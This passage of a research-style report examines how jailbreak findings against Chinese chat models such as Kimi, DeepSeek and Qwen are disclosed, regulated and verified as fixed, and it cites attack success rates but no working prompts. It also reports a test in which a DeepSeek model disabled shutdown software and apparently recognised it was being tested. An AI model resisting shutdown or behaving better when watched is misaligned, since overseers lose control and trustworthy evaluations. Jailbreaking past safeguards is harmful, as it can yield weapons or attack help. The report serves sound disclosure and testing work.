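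The 36% of companies without a channel include many that sell data-science software, a category in which 68% had none. Among companies that provide models, 8% had none, so the 36% does not show that a third of Chinese chat developers lack a channel. Piao and colleagues published their list of companies and their classifications, so readers can look up an individual firm.

The legal protection a policy offers also matters to researchers, because a jailbreak test usually involves sending requests that the service's terms forbid. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% contained some form of safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, compared with 18% of the other policies. Some companies also excluded participants from certain countries, which could affect a Chinese researcher reporting to an American company or an American researcher reporting to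 a Chinese one.

### China's 2021 vulnerability rules

China's Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products have been in force since 1 September 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*. Duan and Xie write in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021) that three authorities issued them jointly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates supervision. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has general responsibility for managing vulnerabilities, and the Ministry of Public Security deals with related crime.

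The rules apply to researchers as well as companies. Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* (2021) notes that they cover the detection, collection and publication of vulnerabilities. In the Chinese version of their review, Duan and Xie list the three groups with duties: providers of hardware and software, network operators, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes vulnerabilities. Everyone else is also barred from illegally collecting, selling or publishing vulnerability information.

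A provider must repair a flaw promptly, release information about it reasonably and help users protect themselves, according to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021). As issued in 2021, the rules set no firm deadline for the repair, but Article 7 gives the provider two days to report a vulnerability to the government through an MIIT platform. If the flaw is in another company's component, the provider must also tell that company immediately. If the rules were applied to jailbreaks, this duty would cover cases such as Baidu's chat service running a DeepSeek model.

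Article 9 limits publication. In particular, a researcher may not:

- publish a vulnerability before the provider has made a remedy available, unless the two discuss it first and MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security assess the case
- exaggerate the danger
- release programs or tools made specially to exploit the flaw
- give unpublished details to an organisation or person abroad, other than the product's provider

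The last restriction matters most for academic work, because research teams often span several countries. A doctoral student in Shanghai could report an unpublished flaw in a foreign company's product to that company, but could not send the details to a co-author in Sydney.

### Does a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

The 2021 rules don't define "security vulnerability", so whether they cover jailbreaks depends on how one reads the term. A broad reading would include them, because a chat app is software, its safeguards are among its functions, and a jailbreak defeats those safeguards with carefully chosen input. The company can also repair the weakness, at least partly, by changing a filter or retraining the model.

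A narrower reading follows the usual aims of computer security and counts something as a product vulnerability only if it threatens the secrecy of data, its integrity or the running of the system. A plain jailbreak threatens none of these, since the attacker doesn't open anyone else's account or change stored data. China also has separate rules for what generative AI services produce, and these would be largely redundant if every prohibited answer were already a product vulnerability.

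Practice so far fits the narrower reading better. Teams at Fudan University and elsewhere in mainland China have published attacks on named services in papers that don't mention a remedy by the company or an assessment by the two ministries. The teams may have judged that the rules didn't apply, or may never have considered them. In either case, a regulator could still take a different view later.

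The narrower reading is probably right for an attack that only produces prohibited text. If the attack also exposes another user's data or runs commands on the company's servers, the rules apply, whatever the researcher calls it. It is less clear whether they cover a leak that sends blocked answers to the user's own browser. The text reaches somebody who asked for it, but the flaw is in ordinary web software.

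If a team in mainland China followed Article 9 in every case as a precaution, it might be unable to publish some results. A developer may never produce a remedy for a jailbreak, and the team would have to wait for one or persuade the ministries to let it publish early. A more workable precaution is to tell the company first, set a date for publication and keep the working prompts out of the paper. If the team believes the attack is a vulnerability in the legal sense, it needs a lawyer's advice before it publishes or writes to anyone abroad.

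### National databases and the 2025 public test

China has two well-known public vulnerability databases, CNVD and CNNVD, besides the MIIT platform that receives companies' mandatory reports. Entries in such databases normally identify a product, the affected versions and a remedy. This format suits a hosted chatbot less well than downloaded software with a version number, because the company can change the chatbot overnight without changing its name, and a jailbreak may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

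Filing an entry also doesn't guarantee that companies will treat the same problem alike. In a January 2026 report, CAICT, a government-affiliated think tank, found no agreed industry procedure for discovering, reporting, assessing and repairing AI risks. Information about vulnerabilities was scattered among companies, with no common platform for sharing it. CAICT warned that, as a result, companies assessed some risks late or repaired them incompletely, and those risks kept spreading. A researcher whose attack works on five services may therefore have to file five reports, and the companies may classify them differently.

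An organised public test avoids some of these difficulties because testers have permission and know where to send their findings. In China's first national public test of AI products, in 2025, testers found 281 vulnerabilities, of which 177 (63%) were specific to large models and 104 were conventional flaws. The 177 may not all be jailbreaks, because flaws specific to large models also include prompt injection and leaks of a model's hidden instructions.

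Outsiders can't judge repair from a total like this. They would need the number of flaws in each product, the date each company received its list, the result of a second test, and a severity rating for each flaw. Without the ratings, they couldn't tell whether a company had repaired 20 trivial flaws and left a serious one unrepaired.

### Outside programmes

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, founded the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in 2024 to pay people who report flaws in generative AI. Unlike most company bounty programmes, it accepts jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of 500 to 1,000 dollars for getting past a model's guardrails and 15,000 dollars for extracting its weights. 0DIN's staff decide whether to pay, under terms that 0DIN (2026) updated on 2 October.

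One of 0DIN's public entries, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak*, lists models from two Chinese developers: Alibaba's Qwen Max, Qwen Plus and Qwen Turbo, and DeepSeek's R1. It also lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini and xAI's Grok 4. The disclosure date in the entry is 13 March 2025, and the publication date is 18 July 2025.

The two dates are 127 days apart, more than the 90 days common in software security, but some companies may have had less time to respond. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 mini in April 2025 and xAI released Grok 4 in July, so a disclosure in March could not have included either model. Somebody must have added them later, and the same may be true of some of the Chinese models. The entry doesn't specify who received the disclosure on 13 March, or when Alibaba and DeepSeek heard about it. It rates below a 3 for both companies on the five-step scale for disclosure statements,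 even though it contains a company's name and a date.

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, pays nothing for reports but passes them to the affected companies and publishes the companies' statements. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on several chat services, including DeepSeek's. DeepSeek replied through the centre, calling the problem a jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", so reports sent this way can reach at least one Chinese developer.

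The note's text lists DeepSeek among the affected services, but its machine-readable version lists DeepSeek's products as "known not affected" by one of the two jailbreaks. A program that read only the status field would collect the opposite of what the text reports, so a reader should check more than one part of a record.

Both programmes are American, which creates a legal risk for researchers in mainland China. If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the 2021 rules, sending unpublished details to either programme could break the ban on giving them to anyone abroad other than the product's provider. Writing directly to Alibaba or DeepSeek avoids this risk. Foreign researchers have less reason to worry about that rule, and an outside programme may help them if they can't read a Chinese reporting form or get an answer from the company.

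### Complaints under the generative AI rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover Zhipu's chat site and Moonshot's Kimi app, but not a foreign laboratory's private copy of either company's model weights. Article 15 requires providers, including those without a bounty programme, to offer an easy way to complain and to publish how they handle complaints and how long they take to reply. Article 18 also lets users complain to the authorities.

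Under Article 14, which 高 quotes in full on this point, a provider that finds illegal content must promptly stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem through measures such as further model training, and report to the relevant authority.

The first steps roughly match changes to filters, which a company can make in hours, and the correction matches slower work on the model itself. However, the words "such as" let a company argue that a better filter is enough of a correction. The government's April 2023 draft was stricter. When users reported prohibited output, it would have required providers to filter it and, within three months, to prevent a recurrence through retraining or similar means. The final version dropped that deadline, so a researcher can't cite Article 14 to demand a retrained model by a particular date.

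Because of the duty to report to the authorities, a private disclosure may also reach the regulator, even if the public doesn't know about it yet. If a researcher sends a company 30 prohibited answers from its own service, the company has now found illegal content and may have to report it. The researcher should assume that officials could see the disclosure, including any names in it.

"Illegal content" covers political speech as well as dangerous instructions. Article 4 lists inciting subversion of state power alongside terrorism, violence and obscenity. A complaint about an accurate answer on a banned subject would therefore start the same process as a complaint about instructions for fraud. This gives researchers who want only the safeguard against dangerous instructions repaired another reason to leave political answers out of their report.

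Article 14 also creates a risk for testers. A provider that finds a user carrying out illegal activities through the service must take steps such as warning the user or suspending the account, then keep records and report the matter. The article has no exception for research. A tester who sends hundreds of requests about fraud may look like a fraudster, so it helps to keep a dated test plan and, where possible, get the company's written permission before testing.

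Later requirements cover testing in more detail. 高 lists duties to check the user's input in every conversation, monitor the service regularly and correct safety problems through targeted training. At least 90% of a sample of the model's outputs must be acceptable. A national standard on the basic security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets out no procedure for reporting a jailbreak.

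A service can meet the 90% threshold while a known jailbreak still works every time. Suppose an assessor samples 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are prohibited responses to the jailbreak and 950 are acceptable responses to other questions. The pass rate is 95%. A certificate based on that sample would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the company had dealt with the reported attack.

A complaint to the regulator puts more pressure on a company than a bounty report does, but gives the researcher less control. Officials may want a fast fix, and the fastest is usually a broad filter that also blocks harmless questions. For most jailbreaks, it is therefore better to report to the company first. A complaint makes more sense when the model's answers could cause serious harm and the company has ignored a clear report with a reasonable deadline.

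## Judging the developer's reply

Researchers need to be sure that a company ignored their report before they complain to a regulator. Some companies fix a flaw without replying, and others reply the same day but change nothing. On the five-step scale for disclosure statements, a paper gets a 4 for either a polite reply or a fix, so a reader still has to work out what the company did.

### Seven kinds of response

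| Response | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The researcher had no answer by a certain date | Whether the report reached the right person, and whether the company acted on it |
| Acknowledgement | The company received the report | Whether anyone there tried the attack |
| Dispute | The company objects to something in the report | Whether the objection is right |
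| Promise of review | The company has said it will look into the matter | Whether it will finish, and whether it will publish the result |
| Announced fix | The company claims to have changed something | Which versions and layers it changed, and whether variants of the attack still work |
| Unannounced change | The attack now succeeds less often | Whether the company repaired the weakness, replaced the model or flagged the tester |
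| Action against the tester's account | The service flagged the tester's activity | Whether anyone at the company has read a report |

A developer's silence is easy to over-interpret. When a news agency writes that a company "did not immediately respond", the company may have had only a few hours before the story went out. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reports that Moonshot missed such a deadline in August 2026, though the story concerned a different kind of finding about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. We can't tell from this whether Moonshot answered the research firm behind the finding.

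A dated request is better evidence because readers can see when the developer was asked to reply. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audits AI models, records that it offered Moonshot a right of reply on 6 August 2026 and promises to add any answer word for word. Its audit of K3 lists the response as pending, though that may only describe the situation when Anzen last edited the document.

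A company can dispute a report's facts, its severity or its category, but only a dispute about facts challenges the test result. When DeepSeek told CERT/CC that the problem was only a jailbreak, it disputed the category, and the attack could still work as described. If a company says it could not reproduce the result, the researcher should ask which version it tested, through which access route and how many times, because an attack that succeeds on one attempt in five will often fail on the first two.

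Account penalties usually start before anyone has filed a report. Baidu, for example, suspended researchers' ERNIE accounts after repeated failed attempts, while they were still testing. A suspension that follows a report can look like retaliation even if an automatic rule caused it and no employee knew who the tester was. The researcher can ask the company for the reason and publish the answer.

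### Mindgard and Moonshot, July to October 2026

The best-documented recent case concerns two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, said it had found in July that a jailbreak could make both models discuss biological weapons and assassinations. The BBC covered the case and obtained a statement from Moonshot.

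| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first email |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Mindgard emails Moonshot, by its own account | 0 |
| About 3 August | Mindgard writes again | 7 |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes | 47 |
| 24 September | Moonshot, which made contact after the BBC asked it for comment, receives the details | 59 |
| 1 October | Fox News reports that Moonshot is investigating | 66 |

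Whether Moonshot acted quickly depends on the starting date. It received the details more than eight weeks after Mindgard's first email, but was investigating within a week of receiving them. Mindgard's two emails may have gone to an address that nobody at Moonshot was watching, or somebody may have read them and done nothing; the dates fit either explanation. Going by the dates, it also seems that the BBC's request, rather than Mindgard's emails, got Moonshot to respond.

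It is arguable whether Mindgard waited long enough. It published after about half the 90 days common in software security, but CERT/CC's normal period is 45 days, and there was little reason to expect a third email to help when Moonshot hadn't answered two. The answer depends partly on what the July emails contained. If they only asked for a contact, Moonshot had nothing to repair until 24 September, 12 days after publication.

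Moonshot probably lost useful time because of the delay. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, notes that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Mindgard sent its first email that same day, so even an instant reply would have come too late to improve the first K3 weights. But Moonshot didn't publish the weights of its next model, K3.1 Pro, until 4 November. If it had received the details on 27 July, it would have had 100 days, rather than 41, to use them in training and testing that model.

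Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard. Fox News' *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons* (2026) confirms that Moonshot was in direct contact with Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan. The investigation in the headline was Moonshot's own, though the headline alone could suggest a government inquiry.

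Mint also reports that Moonshot welcomed outside testing as an important part of improving AI safety. That is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if Moonshot also published an address for testers' reports and a time limit for answering them.

One news search covering the period from 3 October found no statement of the review's outcome. Moonshot may have finished the review and told Mindgard privately. Until one of them publishes a result, the case belongs under "promise of review".

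### How serious was the finding?

Mindgard sells security testing, and alarming results are good advertising for it, so what it demonstrated needs a careful look. Mint reports that the jailbroken models answered questions and offered recommendations and further ideas, but Mindgard did not establish that any of the information about weapons or assassinations would work. A fluent answer about a biological weapon can be wrong at every step. The finding is therefore good evidence that Kimi's safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence that Kimi would help somebody carry out an attack.

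Mindgard also said that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on computing resources connected to the model and reach the internet from there. If that is right, it may be the problem Moonshot should look at first, because a security team can limit what the connected computers are able to do without retraining the model. However, Mint describes no actual attack of this kind.

Garraghan told Fox News that American models had the same problem as Moonshot's and called it a fundamental flaw in the technology. The comparison makes the report fairer to Moonshot, but a fundamental flaw is also less likely to be completely repaired.

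### "Generally refuses at a high rate"

Moonshot also said that its model generally refuses such requests at a high rate. This is compatible with everything Mindgard reported, because a model that refuses nearly every plain request can still answer nearly every request that comes with a particular jailbreak.

Working for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) later measured this combination in a newer Kimi model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% under attack.

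A company's overall refusal rate depends on how many of the harmful requests use an attack. If *a* is that share, *r*₀ the refusal rate for plain requests and *r*₁ the rate under attack, the overall refusal rate is

$$R = (1-a)\,r_0 + a\,r_1$$

For K3.1 Pro, *r*₀ is 99.7% and *r*₁ can be as low as 0.6%. If 10 of every 1,000 harmful requests use the attack, the model still refuses 98.7% of all 1,000 but answers practically all of those ten. The people who sent those ten took the trouble to find a jailbreak, so they are a bigger worry than most of the people who sent the other 990.

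*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found a similar gap in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In May 2026, the model refused every direct harmful request, but three kinds of attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

Moonshot could even have cited the MLCommons jailbreak test in its defence, since K2.6 did better there under attack than on plain questions. Mindgard's result is consistent with this, because a benchmark tests a model against a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker needs only one outside that set that works.

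A high refusal rate in one subject may not extend to another. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators gave it initial access. Since this was a simulation, a refusal might have been overcautious, but the test makes it important to know what Moonshot meant by "such requests".

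A company that answers a jailbreak report with a refusal rate should give the rate under the reported attack, for the model version and access route that the researcher tested. Without those details, the rate describes a set of questions that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Announcements that look like a fix

In October 2026, a few weeks after the Mindgard case became public, Moonshot announced that it had removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot did not present the change as a reply to Mindgard, though someone following the news could easily have taken it for the outcome of the internal review. Removing cybersecurity data would also do nothing about answers on biological weapons or assassinations.

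Even as a cybersecurity measure, the change has limits. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor on Moonshot's internal test. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores.

FAR.AI's result for K3.1 Pro also doesn't prove that Moonshot failed to fix what Mindgard found. The newer model complied with nearly every request under attack, but FAR.AI tested a different model with its own attack. Only a test of Mindgard's jailbreak on K2.6 and K3 Swarm could show whether it still works on those models.

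A statement from Moonshot would close this case only if it named K2.6 and K3 Swarm, gave the date of any change, and specified where the change applied. Figures for how often Mindgard's messages succeeded before and after the change would also help. Moonshot could publish all of this without revealing how the jailbreak works. People running downloaded copies would need separate advice.

Confirmation of a repair is most convincing when it comes from the person who reported the flaw, because they know the attack and can check whether it still works. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's report on its own work, says the organisation's disclosures led OpenAI and Google to make fixes that improved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is better evidence than a company's praise for its own repair, but FAR.AI also has an interest, since the same report announces that it has raised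 over 30 million dollars. Attack success rates from before and after the fixes would have made the claim much stronger.

### The DeepSeek and Qwen reports of early 2025

When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, security firms hurried to test it, and several published findings within days. The fastest documented repair followed a report from the cloud security company Wiz, which had found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. The Wiz researchers told Wired that they hadn't known whom to contact, so they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. The database was locked within about half an hour of those messages, though nobody had replied by the time Wired published its article.

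DeepSeek did not reply to Wiz, but it secured the exposed database quickly. If Wiz had recorded only whether anybody answered, DeepSeek would have looked negligent. Wiz could also confirm the repair itself by checking whether outsiders could still open the database. Jailbreak repairs can rarely be checked so clearly, because a jailbreak may work on only a percentage of attempts.

Wallarm, which sells security for APIs, reported something closer to a jailbreak. It persuaded DeepSeek's chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, told the company, and withheld the technical details. The news site Dark Reading reported that DeepSeek had since fixed the problem. This is the closest these early reports come to a quick, confirmed repair of a jailbreak. The evidence is limited, though, because the attack extracted the chatbot's instructions rather than dangerous content, and there are no published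 success rates to show whether close variants had also stopped working.

In the best-known test of harmful content from those weeks, researchers at the network company Cisco reported that DeepSeek's R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful requests under an automated attack. The 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is about 93% to 100%, so bad luck doesn't explain the result. Wired asked DeepSeek about its safeguards and got no response. No public record was found of Cisco notifying DeepSeek before publication, or of DeepSeek confirming a repair afterwards.

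Alibaba attracted less attention. In the same period, KELA, a threat-intelligence company, reported that it could jailbreak Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that also reads images. No public record of a reply from Alibaba was found, and the 0DIN entry on three other Qwen models doesn't include one.

| Firm | Finding | Company told? | Company's reply | Fix confirmed by an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
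| Wiz | Open DeepSeek database | Yes | None at first | Yes, within about half an hour |
| Wallarm | DeepSeek's hidden instructions revealed | Yes | No text published | Reported fixed, without success rates |
| Cisco | DeepSeek-R1 answered harmful requests | No public record found | None to Wired | No public record found |
| KELA | Qwen2.5-VL jailbroken | No public record found | No public record found | No public record found |

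DeepSeek may have repaired the first two problems because they were much easier to fix. That is a simpler explanation than that it repairs only what embarrasses it or exposes its own secrets. Closing a database requires changing one setting, and a filter can detect the text of the hidden instructions. R1's willingness to answer harmful requests would have needed more training or a broad new filter, and the weights were already public. The table also compares two firms that are known to have told DeepSeek with two that may not have, so it can't separate the effect of a report from the effect of an easy repair.

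### Replies to academic papers

No public record was found of Baidu, Alibaba or Zhipu replying to an academic paper that jailbroke one of its models. The closest thing to a reply is the remark in MasterKey about working with unnamed developers on defences.

The lack of a public reply is weak evidence that a company is indifferent. Many papers give a company little to answer, because they don't report a separate jailbreak success rate for its product or mention sending it the results. A company's communications staff could also reasonably ignore a preprint about a model that the company has since replaced.

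Replies are also easy to miss. A company might answer on a code repository's discussion page or in a WeChat post, which ordinary search engines often don't cover. Its safety team might add the paper's questions to an internal test and mention the work months later in a technical report, without calling it a reply. In Chinese, a useful search combines the company's name and the paper's title with 越狱 (jailbreak) and 回应 (respond). A search for the researchers' names may find a post in which they describe a private exchange with the company.

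I suspect that publicity, more than attitude, explains why Moonshot replied and the other companies apparently didn't. Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment, and there is no record of a similar request for most of the academic papers. Researchers can easily test this by asking the company for comment by a set date, as a journalist would, and publishing any reply.

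## Testing whether the weakness was fixed

When a company says it has fixed a jailbreak, anyone who kept the original messages can send them again. If most now fail, the company may have blocked the published wording, retrained the model or put a different model behind the old name, or the lower success rate may be due to chance. A good replay test can tell these explanations apart, but it has to do more than resend the old messages.

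### Repeating the original test

The second round of tests should use the same questions, wording, language, settings, access route and number of attempts as the first. Testers should record the exact model name and the time with every reply, because a company can replace a hosted model halfway through a test. They also need an account with no history of flagged requests, or they could mistake an account penalty for a repair.

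The judge has to stay the same too, which is difficult if it is a language model that its maker has since updated or withdrawn. A stricter judge can hide a real improvement, and a more lenient one can make it look as if the model improved when it didn't. Researchers can avoid this by saving the answers from the first round and later giving both sets to a single judge, shuffled and unlabelled, so that the same standard applies to all of them.

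A yes-or-no verdict leaves out how useful an answer is. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, therefore also measured detail in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by counting the relevant keywords in each answer. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attack can get a model to comply and still produce a poor answer.

If a model has a 50% chance of answering a particular question, its results in two rounds will differ half the time even if nobody has changed the model. Sending each message several times per round reduces this noise. If the old version is still available, testers can also run it twice on the same day and count how many results differ.

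### Four sets of messages

A replay test needs the original messages, new variants of the attack, unrelated attacks and harmless requests. The table shows invented results for one service before any change and after each of four possible changes. The first three rows give the share of messages that produced harmful answers, and the last row gives the share of harmless requests that the service refused.

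| Messages | Before | Published wording blocked | This kind of attack repaired | General hardening | Too much blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 78% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Fresh variants | 76% | 74% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Unrelated attacks | 60% | 59% | 57% | 15% | 5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 45% |

To someone who sent only the original messages, the weakness would appear fixed in all four cases. With fresh variants, a tester can detect a filter rule that matches only one wording. With unrelated attacks, the tester can distinguish a repair of one kind of attack from general hardening, in which the model resists many kinds. General hardening helps users, but it is weak evidence that the company acted on a particular report, since a new model may be better overall.

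The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in subject and vocabulary. A question about how pharmacies store dangerous medicines is a better test of over-blocking than a request for a poem, because even a crude filter will let the poem through.

Researchers should write the variants during the original study, test them along with the published messages, and keep them private. A developer can train on anything in the paper, so a published variant can't be relied on as a new test. If researchers write the variants only after the developer has replaced the old version of the model, they can show that the attack still works but not how far its success rate has fallen.

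Old public attacks are a poor substitute for fresh variants when testing a fix. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, reports that three of the four models it compared had no successful jailbreaks on two well-known sets of published attacks. That may reflect strong safeguards or training on these widely known attacks, and the result can't show which.

Success rates also don't measure how much work an attack took. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute records how long its testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works in general rather than on a single question. The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but safeguards were improving. If finding an attack takes ten days instead of ten minutes, the model has become harder to misuse, even if the attack works every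 time.

### A fall from 39 unsafe answers to 32

Suppose a tester sends a service 50 attack messages and gets 39 unsafe answers. The company announces a fix, and the same 50 messages now produce 32 unsafe answers. The rate has fallen 14 percentage points, from 78% to 64%, and the company could truthfully say it had cut unsafe answers by 18%.

If we treat the two rounds as independent samples of *n* messages each, the usual 95% interval for the difference between the rates is

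$$(p_1-p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Here the standard error is about 9 points and the margin of error about 18, so the interval runs from roughly −4 to +32 points. The service could have improved a lot or become slightly worse.

This calculation wastes information, because the tester used the same questions both times. A paired test looks at what happened to each question. Say 29 questions drew unsafe answers in both rounds and 8 in neither. Another 10 improved from unsafe to safe, and 3 worsened. Only the 13 that changed tell us anything about the direction. If the company's change had no effect, each of the 13 was as likely to worsen as to improve, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3, in either direction, is

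$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{13}{0}+\binom{13}{1}+\binom{13}{2}+\binom{13}{3}}{2^{13}} = \frac{756}{8192}\approx 0.09$$

The p-value is not below the usual threshold of 0.05, so this result isn't enough to show that the weakness was fixed. It doesn't show that the company did nothing either, because the test is too small to distinguish between the two.

A tester would need about 165 questions in each round, using independent samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 78% to 64%. If both rounds used the same questions, with the same proportion of questions changing in each direction, about 100 would be enough. Both figures assume that results for different questions are independent, so the tester would need more if many questions shared one attack prompt, as in MasterKey.

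Even if a fall in the attack's success rate from 78% to 64% were statistically convincing, the attack would still work nearly two times in three. The result would also apply only to the messages tested until someone tried variants of them. A good report gives the size of the fall as well as the *p*-value, because with thousands of questions even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant.

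### FAR.AI and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The clearest published result of this kind for a Chinese hosted model comes from May 2026, when Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API to send V4-Pro harmful requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Direct requests all failed, but the three attacks mentioned earlier succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area.

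Someone had already shared one of the three attacks on social media as a jailbreak of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on V4-Pro in 100% of cases without modification, and the team spent about 15 minutes on it. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time overall.

The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding. That doesn't prove that its answers about weapons were correct, but it makes it less likely that they were all confident nonsense.

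Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of questions or explain how they judged the answers. If 99.6% is a simple share of replies, there were at least 223 replies, because one failure in any smaller number rounds to 99.5% or less. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result, although a lenient judge could have raised the percentage.

The study also gives no "before" success rate for the public attack on V3.2 with the same questions. That gap would be serious if the researchers were claiming a fix, but it hardly matters here because an attack that works every time cannot have become noticeably weaker. One round is enough to show that a known attack still works, while proving a repair takes both rounds and the control messages.

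The researchers conclude that DeepSeek had left a known weakness completely unrepaired. That conclusion is fair for V4-Pro on the API in May 2026, but the test didn't cover DeepSeek's app, which may have had other filters.

We found no public record of FAR.AI telling DeepSeek about the weakness before publishing it. Struppek and colleagues describe only a general policy of disclosing "patchable" weaknesses to developers and sharing the others with the wider community. That scores 1 on the five-step scale for disclosure statements. They may have considered this weakness unpatchable because V4-Pro's weights were public. But DeepSeek could still have added a filter to its own API, so a private report would have been worthwhile. DeepSeek could also have learned of the attack on V3.2 from social media.

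### Did anyone test the later DeepSeek versions?

DeepSeek updated V4-Pro on 13 August 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), the company posted, and later removed, a short note on its website crediting the new version with much better "agentic capabilities" (skill at carrying out multi-step tasks). That phrase does not suggest that the update fixed a jailbreak.

DeepSeek later paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to assess the model. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, says Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one. The assessment covered five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, and loss of human control. DeepSeek had promised not to alter or block the findings, which makes them more credible than an ordinary company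 announcement. But a finding that the model is substantially safer across several areas doesn't establish how often a particular attack succeeds.

A second Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested the October update of V4.1-Flash without funding or special access from DeepSeek. It ran 34 evaluations and found stronger safety controls than in earlier V4 models, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The tests examined how the model behaves as an agent, for example whether it would disable software meant to shut it down. It did so in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was near, and in 2% when told to allow the shutdown. A developer can improve this behaviour without improving resistance to jailbreaks, or the reverse.

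Fangcun's dates also show why testers should record the version with every reply. The testing ran from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek didn't release the October update until the 17th. Fangcun may have spent the earlier days testing older models for comparison, in which case separate dates for each model would make that clear. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it is observed, the results of any replay test can look too favourable.

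Searches found no public record of anyone repeating FAR.AI's attacks on the August version of V4-Pro or on V4.1-Flash. The three teams' results are compatible with a full repair, a partial one or none. To settle this, a tester would need FAR.AI's questions and would have to check which model was answering, because DeepSeek began redirecting V4-Pro requests to another model in September.

### Comparisons between successive versions

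Two versions of a model can be compared directly only if the same team tests both with the same questions, attacks, setup and judge. Few published results for Chinese models meet that standard.

| Versions | Who tested them | Like for like? | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.1 | FlagEval | Yes | 66.7%, then 34.4% |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Tong and colleagues | Largely | 18.00%, then 0.73% |
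| Doubao-Seed-1.6 and 1.8 | Tong and colleagues | Largely | 3.93%, then 4.60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-0528 | Cisco, then CAISI | No | 100%, then 94% |
| Kimi K2.5 and K3.1 Pro | Tong and colleagues, then FAR.AI | No | 0.73%, then up to 99.4% |

The two results from Tong and colleagues are largely comparable, though the access route may have differed between versions. The fall for Kimi covers five attack methods, so it looks more like general hardening than a block on one wording. However, Moonshot may have trained K2.5 on those methods, which were already known. Testing new variants of them would help to show which explanation is right.

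The tests of Kimi K2.5 and K3.1 Pro used different questions and attacks, so the last row alone doesn't show that Kimi's safeguards became much weaker between the two versions. Nobody has published a result for FAR.AI's attack on K2.5, and it might have worked just as well there.

The row for R1 can mislead in the opposite direction. The 100% comes from Cisco's test of 50 requests, which Dyos (2025) publicized in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. The 94% comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025. The six-point difference isn't evidence of a repair, because CAISI used its own requests and a different attack.

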